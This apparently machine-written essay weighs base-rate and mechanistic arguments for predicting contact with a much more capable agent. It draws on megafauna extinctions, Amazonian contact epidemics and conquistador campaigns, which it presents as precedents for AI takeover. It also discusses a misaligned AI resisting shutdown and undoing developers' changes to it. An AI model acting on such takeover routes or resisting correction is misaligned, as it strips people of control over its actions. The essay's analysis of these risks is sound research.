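# Base rates and mechanistic arguments in predicting contact with a much more capable agent

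## The question and the two ways of answering it

What would happen if humanity met an agent much more capable than itself, and what evidence could help predict the outcome? The agent might be an artificial intelligence (AI) that people build, or a civilisation from another star. People try to predict the outcome in two ways. Some tally the outcomes of past meetings between stronger and weaker parties. Others argue from how such an agent would work, based on what physics lets it know and compute and how its makers will build and organise it.

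Contact means the start of sustained interaction between two parties, including the case where one party builds the other. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) use the word more broadly in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, counting any way in which extraterrestrials affect humanity, even if astronomers only detect them from afar. They accept that nobody can know how contact would go before it happens, but think that existing information supports educated guesses. People can inspect the AI systems they are building, which they can't do with extraterrestrials. But humanity has not yet met any agent far more capable than itself, so in both cases it has no outcomes of its own to count.

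### Predicting a building project in two ways

Both ways of reasoning also apply to a more ordinary question, such as how long it will take to build a hospital. A planner can list the tasks, estimate how long each will take, work out which tasks must wait for others, and add up the times in the longest chain to get, say, 28 months. This is a mechanistic argument, which is a prediction based on how the parts of a system work and interact rather than on how often similar cases ended a certain way.

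The planner can also ignore the tasks and ask how long similar buildings took. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, works through this case in its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* for officials who appraise public projects. Past specialist hospitals and other unusual buildings ran over their planned duration by 39% on average, so a 28-month plan becomes a forecast of about 39 months. Those past buildings are the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. The 39% is an average, not a frequency, but such records also yield frequencies. For example, Bartlett, Budzier and colleagues report in *Optimism Bias and Contingency at Homes England* that seven in ten building projects cost more than planned.

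HM Treasury lets planners adjust the average down for causes of delay that they have dealt with, for example by hiring a contractor who has delivered this type of building before. Each cause accounts for an estimated share of past overruns. In the worked example, the planner deals fully with four causes and partly with a fifth, a weak business case. This removes 23.8% of the uplift, reducing it from 39% to 29.7% and the forecast from 39 months to about 36. The planner is using knowledge of mechanisms to correct a forecast based on past cases. The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of class. A general hospital counts as a standard building, and standard buildings overran by only 4%, so the same 28-month plan would then give a forecast of 29 months.

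Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the two approaches their usual names. Taking the outside view means predicting from a class of similar cases, and taking the inside view means predicting from the details of the case at hand. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman traces the distinction to a team that set out in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year's work, the members privately estimated how much longer they needed, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, about comparable teams. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished, and that none of the others had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He had already known this when he gave an estimate similar to everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years after the estimates.

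Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast in that case a fluke, and it takes experiments to find out how far to trust the method. The story is also weaker evidence against mechanistic arguments than it looks, because Kahneman's team had no worked-out account of what makes a textbook project long or short. It extrapolated from the couple of chapters it had written, which turned out to be easier than the rest. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will stand also takes the inside view, but has far better reason to rely on it.

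Even careful, formal risk models can have the same fault. Analysts list the risks to a project and simulate their combined effect, but Bartlett and colleagues note that these models often give a narrower range of outcomes than past projects would suggest, because analysts can list only the risks they have thought of.

### The same split over AI

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, compares the two kinds of reasoning about AI that far exceeds human ability. The record of past technologies is fairly reassuring. Many countries banned asbestos and leaded fuel, engineers made cars and aircraft safer, and societies usually coped eventually, though often after too much harm. Nielsen doubts that this record is a good guide to such AI, because physics may allow a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure with which one person could destroy the world.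 If such recipes exist, safety depends on AI systems failing to find them, on safeguards that keep people from getting them, or on nobody being willing and able to use them.

Nielsen gives an example of how a long record can mislead. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, Ice-9 is a form of water that stays solid at room temperature and freezes any ordinary water it touches, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans. A sceptic may point out that the molecules in the oceans have fallen into many arrangements over the Earth's history without producing such a crystal. Nielsen agrees that this makes Ice-9 unlikely to arise by chance in the next thousand years or so. But it is poor evidence about whether somebody could design Ice-9, because the record comes from random mixing rather than deliberate search, and even a fairly simple arrangement may be too improbable to have turned up by accident.

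Mechanistic arguments also have a gap, because nobody can write down the routes to catastrophe that only a superhuman agent could find. As Nielsen points out, any route that a person can describe in detail does not require superhuman intelligence. Forecasters can be more confident about what such an agent could not do, such as break the laws of physics.

People who argue from history can answer the claim that AI is unprecedented with a warning from Bartlett and colleagues, who say that project teams tend to think their own project is unique and so ignore everyone else's experience, though unique projects are rare. The warning is less persuasive outside construction. Bartlett and colleagues ask for at least 20 to 30 similar finished projects and use statistical analysis to decide which ones are comparable. Nobody has 20 past encounters between humanity and a more capable agent to draw on,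 and anyone who substitutes other encounters has to show that they are similar enough.

### Outcomes that debates run together

Even a well-chosen set of cases gives a useful number only if the forecaster says what to count. Debates about contact run together at least five outcomes for the weaker party:

- extinction, in which every member dies
- large loss of life, in which many die but the party survives
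- disempowerment, the lasting loss of control over one's own future, with or without loss of life
- coexistence, in which both parties continue and the weaker one keeps control of its future
- benefit, in which the weaker party ends up better off than it would have been without the contact.

Each of these outcomes has its own base rate. In an invented record of 100 meetings, the weaker party died out in 5 and survived but permanently lost control of its future in 50. The base rate of extinction is 5%, and the base rate of disempowerment is 55%, because a party that dies out also loses control. Quoting the 55% in a discussion of human extinction would overstate the record elevenfold, and quoting only the 5% to reassure people would leave out the 50 meetings in which the weaker party survived without control, which they might also reasonably fear.

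The outcomes can also combine in ways that are hard to classify. A population can lose many lives and later regain control, or grow richer and healthier under rulers it can never remove. Baum and colleagues discuss the "Zoo Hypothesis", on which extraterrestrials already know about the Earth but leave it alone, as people do with a wildlife preserve. Nobody on Earth would die as a result or notice anything. Whether this counts as coexistence or disempowerment depends on whether a party controls its future when a stronger one could take that control away at any time.

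Baum and colleagues sort their scenarios into beneficial, neutral and harmful, and divide the harmful ones by whether the extraterrestrials intend the harm. They list many harmful scenarios but caution that this does not make harm likely, and they offer no probabilities. The proportion of harmful scenarios in such a list reflects what its compilers could imagine, so it is not a base rate.

Nielsen objects instead to asking for a single "probability of doom", because the outcome depends on choices that people can still make. Nielsen reports hearing staff at AI companies use the phrase fatalistically, as if their own decisions had no effect on the outcome. Forecasters can meet most of this objection by making their predictions conditional, giving one probability if governments and companies act in a certain way and another if they do not. But past cases are rarely sorted by how the weaker parties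 acted, so a base rate averages over whatever they did.

### What "more capable" means

The size of the gap in capability matters because it affects whose aims decide the outcome. Baum and colleagues expect any extraterrestrials we meet to be far ahead of us. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so another civilisation has probably had its technology for much longer, and one that can cross or signal across interstellar space has already done something that humans have not mastered. Contact would then go largely as the extraterrestrials wished, and whether it went well or badly for humanity would depend on their values. Humanity would almost certainly lose a fight, perhaps so badly that civilisation would end, but a well-disposed visitor could help to solve many human problems.

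The argument assumes that one party can be "ahead" of another overall. People discussing AI often express this assumption as a ladder from narrow AI, which does one thing well, to human-level AI and then to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that agents can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and an agent can do well with some and badly with others. To rank agents this way, someone would have to divide these tasks into types, weight each type, and combine the scores. Equally reasonable weights might give the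 same system very different scores. Human ability isn't a neutral standard either, because it reflects what one species happens to be good at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with occasional errors that few humans would make.

They conclude that a bizarre mistake, such as an image classifier confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, does not show that a system lacks outstanding general ability, any more than optical illusions show that humans lack it. They also conclude that a high IQ test score does not show that a system has broad abilities.

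The objection narrows the question about contact but does not rule it out. Two agents can sometimes be compared without a single scale. If one does at least as well as the other in every domain and better in some, it is more capable however the domains are weighted. Hardly any real pair meets this condition. Humans, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark, cannot detect electrical fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation. But only some abilities matter when interests conflict. Dolphins' superior sonar gives them no influence over how many boats humans put to sea. For predicting contact, one agent is more capable than another if it is better at reaching its goals across most of the domains in which the two could conflict.

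Part of the objection still applies to the word "most", because using it requires counting domains, and there is no uniquely right way to count them. Any sensible count will give the same answer when the advantage is broad, but if it is patchy, a forecaster has to name the abilities on which the prediction relies. An uneven profile also allows outcomes that are easy to miss when agents are ranked on a ladder. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that humans will probably keep some strengths for as long as AI systems differ from them in architecture. If an AI needs those strengths and cannot replace them, humans have something to bargain with.

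### Why the question arises now, and the evidence on it

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that the proof came from work with Claude, an AI model from Anthropic. The developers and users of Lean, the computer language the proof is written in, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's newest models also solved two open problems in black hole physics and made substantial progress on robotics tests.

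Success in mathematics means that people have to consider the prospect of an AI system more capable than humanity in the domains where the two could conflict, while they are still deciding how to build such systems. That success does not make a system more capable than humanity in those domains.

Base-rate arguments draw on past encounters between species and between human societies. The encounters between species are the basis for the second-species argument, which holds that more capable AI would leave humans in the position where humans have left other apes. Mechanistic arguments start from physical limits on what any agent can know and compute, or from how people will build AI systems, divide work among them and supervise them. The track record of forecasting methods is evidence about how much to trust each kind of argument.

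## What happened when humans met other species

Humans have met thousands of less capable species, and these meetings are the largest record of how a wide gap in capability affects the weaker side. People who make the second-species argument use this record to ask what would happen to humans in the animals' position.

### The argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once they share the world with substantially more intelligent machines. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he points out that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans.

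Richard Ngo gave the second-species argument its name in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can. Ngo worries that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary". Carlsmith admits that this is "very far from airtight logic".

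The research group AI Impacts (2024), in *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, fills in the steps:

1. When humans and other animals want to use the same land in different ways, humans usually prevail.
2. Humans prevail because of their superior cognitive abilities.
3. AI will surpass humans in those abilities.
4. Therefore humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value.

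The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone, because a very capable AI might have no goals that conflict with what humans want. Ngo adds the premises that the AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals and that those goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes humans would not want. Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of all this happening if people make no concerted effort to prevent it. Past meetings between humans and animals are evidence about what happens when a more capable party's goals conflict with a weaker party's interests, but not about what goals an AI will have.

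All three objections that AI Impacts lists concern the link between intelligence and dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not clearly dominate them. Calculators are better than any person at arithmetic but control nothing. Humans may owe their position less to individual brains than to culture, the knowledge and tools that they store and pass on.

Elephants are cleverer than moths but do not dominate them, so the cleverer species does not always win. But the two hardly compete for anything, so there is no conflict that greater intelligence could help elephants win. Calculators are better than humans at arithmetic but do not dominate them either, which shows that one narrow ability is not enough. Nor does such an ability protect a species from a more capable one. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, gives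 the example of chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than humans but survive only because humans allow it.

The point about culture is probably right, but it changes the argument more than it weakens it. Ngo expects AI systems to copy themselves and learn from one another. If culture made humans dominant, the closest parallel to humanity is a large population of AI systems that share what they learn, rather than a single highly intelligent system.

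### Large mammals

The best-documented part of the record is the loss of megafauna (large animals) while *Homo sapiens* spread around the world. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) counted 177 mammal species weighing at least 10 kg that disappeared from the world, or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The table combines these counts with the ranking of regions in a later review, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024).

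| Continent | Large mammal species lost | First humans there | Severity of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | The human lineage evolved there | Moderate south of the Sahara |
| Asia | 38 | Earlier kinds of human | Moderate in the tropical south, more severe in the north |
| Europe | 19 | Earlier kinds of human | More severe |
| North America | 43 | *Homo sapiens* | Even more severe |
| South America | 62 | *Homo sapiens* | Even more severe |
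| Australasia | 26 | *Homo sapiens* | Near-total |

The counts add up to more than 177 because some species disappeared from more than one continent. The continents also started with different numbers of species, so comparing losses requires rates. To get them, Sandom and colleagues divided the land into 229 regions, mostly countries or parts of large countries, and calculated the share of large mammal species each had lost. Uruguay lost 78% and California 53%, while no region in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13%.

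Sandom and colleagues then tested two explanations for these differences. One was climate, which they measured by how much and how fast temperature and rainfall had changed between the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, and today. The other was how long the animals had lived alongside hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. Hominins evolved in sub-Saharan Africa, and earlier hominins had lived across most of Eurasia long before *Homo sapiens* arrived. In Australia and the Americas, *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin the animals had met.

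Hominin history alone accounted for 64% of the variation in losses between regions, while the best climate-only model accounted for 20%. Adding climate to hominin history barely improved the fit, and temperature made a difference only in Eurasia. South America and sub-Saharan Africa went through similar climate changes but had very different losses.

The 64% measures how well hominin history predicts where losses were heavy, not the share of extinctions that humans caused. The 229 regions are also not separate encounters, because neighbouring regions lost many of the same species. The pattern held when Sandom and colleagues corrected for this similarity, but it still comes from a handful of continents.

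Svenning and colleagues add evidence from timing. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe as the last one, but none removed large animals while leaving small ones. Elephants and their relatives had lived through intense swings in climate for 18 million years in Europe and 16 million in North America before they disappeared. The losses also came at different times in different places: mostly between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago in Australia and New Guinea, starting about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, and only about 600 years ago in New Zealand. Spores of fungi that grow on dung record how abundant large herbivores were. In Australia the spores decline around 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. Svenning and colleagues conclude that humans were the main cause, but accept that the question remains controversial.

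Australia is the hardest case, because the extinctions happened near the limit of what radiocarbon can date. In *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016) used 659 reliable fossil ages to estimate when 16 genera (groups of related species) died out, and found no correlation between those dates and six records of past climate. They allow that climate may have played a secondary part, or a local one too small for continent-wide data to reveal. Australia also lacks direct evidence of people interacting with the animals, so the case against humans there rests largely on timing and on ruling out other causes.

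One set of estimates puts human arrival in Australia at about 55,600 years ago and the peak of extinctions about 13,500 years later. By this dating, ten genera that died out between about 44,000 and 35,000 years ago were still alive 10,000 years after contact, so a count made then would have recorded them as survivors. A base rate of extinction therefore depends on how long after contact it is measured, and a weaker party that has survived so far may still be in decline.

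The people who caused these losses need not have intended them. Saltré and colleagues cite models in which small groups of hunters with stone tools could wipe out slow-breeding animals across a continent. If each generation of hunters kills slightly more animals than are born, the population shrinks to nothing, perhaps too slowly for any hunter to notice. In Ngo's version of the argument, AI has large-scale goals that conflict with human ones. The hunters had no such goals, so the animal record suggests that a more capable party can destroy a weaker one without them.

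Africa's mild losses have at least two explanations. First, African animals may have had time to adapt because they evolved alongside hominins whose hunting improved gradually. On this view, a capability gap that opens slowly is less dangerous than one that opens suddenly. Second, the most vulnerable African species may have died out before the count began. Svenning and colleagues report that sabre-toothed cats disappeared from sub-Saharan Africa in the Early Pleistocene, which ended about 770,000 years ago, and that the number of very large herbivore species began to fall in the same period. If earlier hominins caused those losses, the 13% leaves out much of the damage. Even if the first explanation is right, the animals adapted over hundreds of thousands of years, far longer than people will have to adapt to AI, though people can also learn and plan.

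### Other kinds of human

The figures for megafauna leave out other members of the genus *Homo*, which were much closer to *Homo sapiens* in ability. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in 2015 why the Neanderthals never "flicked the off switch to humanity", though they had reasons to. He answered that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this.

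Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia and disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of *Homo sapiens* spreading through Europe. The two groups interbred, and most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry roughly 2% Neanderthal DNA. Researchers disagree about how much competition, absorption into a larger population, unstable climate and the weaknesses of small, inbred groups each contributed to the decline. *Homo floresiensis*, a human about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until around 50,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* was moving through the region at about that time, but nobody has found evidence that the two met.

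These cases do not give a usable rate. Neanderthals, *Homo floresiensis* and the Denisovans, an Asian population known mainly from its DNA, have all disappeared as separate populations, which gives a rate of 100%. But Neanderthals and Denisovans have living descendants, so the rate falls to one in three if it counts only populations that left no known descendants. The denominator could also change with the next fossil or a new decision about what counts as a species. If *Homo floresiensis* died out before *Homo sapiens* reached Flores, it does not belong in a record of meetings.

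The Neanderthal case suggests that a weaker party can disappear even when the gap in ability is not huge. Neanderthals made tools and hunted large game, and they needed much the same food and shelter as the modern humans who moved into their territory. How much two parties' needs overlap may matter as much as the gap in ability.

### Changing the denominator

The share of species lost depends heavily on which species are counted. Only 11 of the 57 species of land herbivore weighing at least a tonne survived to the year 1000, a loss that Svenning and colleagues put at 81%. But there are roughly 6,500 living species of mammal, most of them small, and the 177 large mammals that Sandom and colleagues count as lost equal less than 3% of that number. Very few plants, insects and other small animals went extinct in the same period, apart from species that depended on megafauna, such as some scavenging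 birds and dung beetles. Anyone who uses this record to estimate a probability for AI, as the economist Zach Freitas-Groff has done, must first choose which species to count.

Species that survived contact with humans have often declined too. Svenning and colleagues cite a study of the genomes of 139 living species of large mammals. More than 90% of them declined steeply, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and none showed a significant increase. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the global list of threatened species, now classes about 47% of living mammal species over 10 kg as vulnerable or worse. Some large animals have recovered where people became more tolerant of them. Europe has more than 160 times as many beavers as in the 1960s, and about 19 times as many wolves. Because these recoveries depended on that tolerance, they could be reversed if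 people became less tolerant again.

A few species became far more numerous through contact with humans. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, although their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. Farmers grow wheat on more than 200 million hectares. Rats travelled on ships to almost every inhabited coast, and they did well without anyone wanting them to because they breed fast, eat what people waste and are hard to get rid of. Cattle multiplied because people wanted their meat, milk and labour, and people decide when each animal breeds and dies. Whether cattle benefited from contact with humans therefore depends on whether success means a large population or control over their own future.

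Several traits raised the risk of loss:

- **Size.** Among surviving large mammals too, the heaviest species declined most.
- **Slow breeding.** A species that has few young cannot make up for even light hunting.
- **Usefulness.** People hunted large animals for food and materials. Being useful saved only the species that people could keep and breed.
- **Competition for land.** Large animals need a lot of space, and farmers and herders wanted the same ground.
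- **Inexperience.** Animals that had never met a hominin had no reason to fear one.

Intelligence did not protect the weaker party, since most elephant species died out. Adaptability did not help either. Svenning and colleagues note that many of the lost species could live in a range of climates and eat a range of foods. In North America, according to work that Sandom and colleagues cite, species with small ranges were no more likely to die out than widespread ones. So it is not very reassuring that humans live almost everywhere and can eat almost anything.

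Humans share several of the risky traits. They are large, breed slowly and occupy much of the best land. But a forecaster can't assume that the same traits would put humans at risk from AI. Size was dangerous mainly because large animals have few young, yield a lot of meat and need space. An AI system has no use for meat, though its goals might require land or energy. To decide which traits would matter, the forecaster needs a mechanistic argument about the AI's goals and what humans have that it could use.

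### Does a baby control its mother?

The animal record would be less worrying if less intelligent parties often controlled more intelligent ones. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told a conference in August 2025 that the only example is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*).

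In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton said that evolution made mothers unable to bear the sound of their babies crying, that hormones reward them for nurturing, and that they really care about their babies. He wants developers to build AI that cares about people in the same way. Even if such an AI could rewrite its own code, it would not want to stop caring, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts. Hinton does not think current systems are like this. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that their main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them. The next month, Hinton called AIs "alien beings" (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

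Whether Hinton's claim is true depends on what counts as control. A weaker party keeps control of its future only if it gets its way on most matters that affect that future when the two sides want different things, and if the stronger party cannot end the arrangement whenever it likes. Care or influence alone is not enough. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and who looks after it, and the baby cannot stop her if she neglects it. Its mother's wish to look after it protects the baby, as do other adults who may step in.

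Pets influence their owners in much the same way. A cat can train its owner to open a door or serve breakfast early, but the owner decides whether the cat may breed and when a vet should put it down. It is hard to see why a baby's influence over its mother would count as control if a cat's influence over its owner does not, and if both count, Hinton's example is not the only one.

Parasites can make a host act against its own interests. *Invisible Designers* (Del Giudice, 2019) reviews how parasites manipulate behaviour and suggests that nervous systems may have evolved partly to resist them. In two of its examples, a fungus makes "zombie ants" climb a plant and clamp onto it before they die, and worms make "kamikaze crickets" jump into water, where the worms can breed. *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that must get into a cat to complete its life cycle, appears to make rats and mice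 less afraid of the smell of cat urine, according to National Geographic.

A parasite without a brain can therefore override an animal that has one, at least for a particular behaviour. The parasite does not plan this, and it does not control most of what the host does. It can do this because it is inside the host's body and its effects on the host have been shaped by many generations of natural selection. AI developers can also change their systems from the inside, and can do so deliberately. But a highly capable AI might find and undo those changes, whereas a rat cannot examine its own brain and remove the parasite.

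Human institutions come closest to the kind of control that matters here. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive who understands the business far better than they do, and elected ministers with no military training give orders to generals. This control covers many decisions and can hold even when the more expert party objects. It works because the gap in ability is small and other people as able as the general will enforce the minister's orders. If every officer sided with the general, the minister would have little power. To control AI much more capable than any human in this way, people would need other AI systems to enforce their orders and stay on their side. Hinton makes a similar point in the interview with Zhao, where he says that only other "AI mothers" could restrain a rogue one.

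If control means influence, Hinton is wrong that a baby and its mother are the "only" example of a less capable party controlling a more capable one, and if it means having the final say, they are not an example. Mothers and babies are better evidence that a far more capable party can reliably look after a weaker one. Hinton seems to accept this, telling Zhao that in such a future "we are the babies". Humans would then be safe and perhaps happy, but disempowered.

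### Gorillas did not build humans

The main objection to the second-species argument is that gorillas had no part in deciding what humans would be like. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2024), gorillas' ancestors gave rise to the human line by chance, while people are developing AI deliberately. Carlsmith makes the same point about comparisons with an alien invasion, noting that "we get to build the aliens in question". Developers choose what to train a system on, test it before release and decide what it may do. Animal breeders also shaped the temperament of dogs and cattle, which is why some people treat domestication as a model of AI development, but those animals never became more capable than their breeders.

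The usual reply is that design helps only if it succeeds. Russell argues that people cannot write down what they want completely and correctly, and that a machine pursuing a flawed objective will resist being switched off because it cannot achieve the objective if it is off. Ngo's report gives two reasons in its conclusion for expecting misaligned goals: human desires are complex, and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. These arguments are mechanistic and date from 2019 and 2020 respectively. How far they still hold depends on how well developers can now shape what their systems do.

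The objection and the reply together limit what the animal record can contribute to a forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI with badly designed goals would take control from humans 80% of the time, and a well-designed one never would. If designers fail one time in ten, the overall risk is 8%. If they fail half the time, it is 40%. The record of mammal extinctions is, at best, evidence about the 80%. Russell mocks the argument that machines will never kill millions of humans because they never have, and counting extinctions has a similar weakness when the question is how often AI developers will fail.

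## What happened when stronger human societies met weaker ones

People who met a more powerful society could bargain with it, play rival groups off against each other or copy its weapons, none of which animals could do with humans. People facing AI might be able to do the same, so in that respect meetings between human societies resemble contact with AI more closely than meetings between humans and animals do. But the gap in capability was much smaller than the gap between humans and animals, because both sides were human and differed mainly in technology, organisation, experience and immunity to disease.

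### Losses and recovery in Brazil

The best figures come from Brazil, where many Indigenous societies had their first lasting contact with outsiders in the twentieth century. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) uses censuses of 238 surviving societies. It dates contact from the start of sustained peaceful relations with missionaries, government workers or other Brazilians, although disease and violence often arrived earlier.

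Population estimates from before contact exist for 22 societies. On average, these estimates date from 45 years before contact and are 5.5 times the population at contact. Another calculation covers 24 societies with a census at contact and at least one more in the next 20 years. They lost a further 43% of their population on average and reached their lowest point about nine years after contact. A society of 1,000 people that suffered both average losses would have about 180 people at contact and about 100 at its lowest point. This is only an illustration, because the averages come from two small, different sets of societies.

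About 85% of the societies grew overall in the period after contact, most of them by 3% to 4% a year, which is among the fastest rates ever recorded for humans. Even at 4% a year, the society that had shrunk to 100 people would need nearly 60 years to return to 1,000. Not all of the growth came from births, because some societies also merged or took in migrants.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that every surviving society went through a population crash, but only about a third of their records show one. They infer the other crashes from small populations that later grew fast. Three in four of the societies with a recorded crash lost more than 80% of their people.

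The sample of 238 societies also includes only survivors. Hamilton and colleagues report that European colonisation wiped out about 75% of Brazil's known Indigenous societies and more than 95% of the Indigenous population. If the survivors are the remaining quarter, the 85% of them that grew are only about 21% of the original societies. A forecaster who looked only at survivors would put the base rate of recovery four times too high. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when some kinds of case are more likely than others to be recorded. Even 21% may be too high, because some societies probably disappeared before anyone recorded them.

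A society's population at contact strongly affected its risk of dying out. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, a society of two people had a 98% chance of extinction within a century, while one of more than 500 had a chance close to zero. In a very small group, a few unlucky deaths can leave nobody able to have children.

Many of these societies suffered a large loss of life and later recovered in numbers, but none has regained the independence it had before colonisation. They live under Brazilian law, and illegal loggers, miners and squatters threaten their land.

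### Why fewer people died in later contacts

Disease killed most of the people who died after contact. A population that has never been exposed to measles or influenza has no immunity, so adults and children fall ill together, and few people are well enough to fetch food or look after the sick. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles records of 117 epidemics that killed more than 11,000 people in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The median epidemic struck a society of 180 people and killed 32 within a year, but death rates ranged from under 1% to 97%.

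The death rate fell over the century, and it also fell the longer a society had been in contact. Walker and colleagues fitted a statistical model with both effects:

ln(m) = −1.422 − 0.031s − 0.016(t − 1963)

Here m is the share of the population that an epidemic kills per year, s is the number of years since contact, and t is the calendar year. At first contact, s is zero, and the model gives a death rate of 24% in 1963 and about 10% in 2015. For a 1963 epidemic in a society contacted 20 years earlier, it gives about 13%.

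Individual epidemics vary widely around this trend, and the calendar year alone accounts for only 19% of the variation in death rates. Recent evidence is also limited, since only four of the epidemics happened after 2000. All four killed fewer than 5% of the population, but two were outbreaks of hepatitis, which is rarely as deadly as measles.

The planned contacts give a better idea of why outcomes differed. In 1978, missionaries and anthropologists contacted a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay. They injected antibiotics when respiratory infections turned into pneumonia and brought food to the sick. One of the 25 died from causes related to the contact. The following year, a missionary family contacted 35 Puerto Barra Ache and stayed to care for them, and none died.

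Other contacts went badly when the carers left. Missionaries looked after the Yora in Peru for up to six months, then went on leave, and dozens of Yora died within a few weeks. In 1975, many people died in another Ache community when the missionaries who had cared for the community for a year took a holiday.

These are only a few cases, and Kim Hill, one of the researchers who report them, was present at some of the contacts and favours planned contact. With one death among 25 people, the true risk could also have been anywhere from below 1% to about 20%. But the deaths that followed the carers' departure are hard to explain unless the care had been keeping people alive. Genetic differences cannot explain the fall in death rates over a few decades, because populations do not evolve that fast. Walker and colleagues think better immunity and better health care both contributed, but they cannot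 separate their effects.

The death rate therefore depended on which diseases arrived and on what the stronger party chose to do about them, and the weaker party had little influence over either. The rate fell even as the outsiders' technological lead grew. Walker and colleagues note that many of today's contacts are with loggers, miners and drug traffickers, who bring no doctors.

Avoiding contact may not be safe either. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill, 2016) used satellite images to track the forest clearings of eight isolated groups for 10 to 14 years. One group had about 400 people and was growing. The other seven had fewer than 120 people each and showed no sizeable growth. These population estimates were based on the area of cleared land, so they could have missed people who moved away or gave up farming.

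Some supporters of contact recommend it where a group is not growing and a well-equipped team can stay for years. Governments in Brazil, Colombia and Peru generally leave isolated groups alone, and campaigners such as Survival International oppose forcing contact on people who avoid it. Under either policy, the group's survival depends on outsiders, because a medical team has to stay or a government has to keep loggers and miners out.

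### Small forces against large empires

The Brazilian figures mostly concern deaths, while Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) examines how a weaker party loses control. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a post for AI Impacts, he argues that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over the world. His evidence is three campaigns by small European forces in the early sixteenth century.

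Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. The inhabitants later drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. Cortés regrouped with the Tlaxcalans, who were enemies of the Aztecs, and took the city in 1521.

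Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He captured the emperor in an ambush, gave orders through him and eventually killed him. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital. The Spaniards did not complete the conquest until 1572, about 40 years after Pizarro captured the emperor.

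Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean by capturing its main ports with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers at a time. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in some battles they had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even with a tiny share of the world's resources, only a modest lead in technology and cunning, little knowledge of the region, and infighting. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training would have conquered Mexico, and suspects that the Europeans also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy because they had conquered people before.

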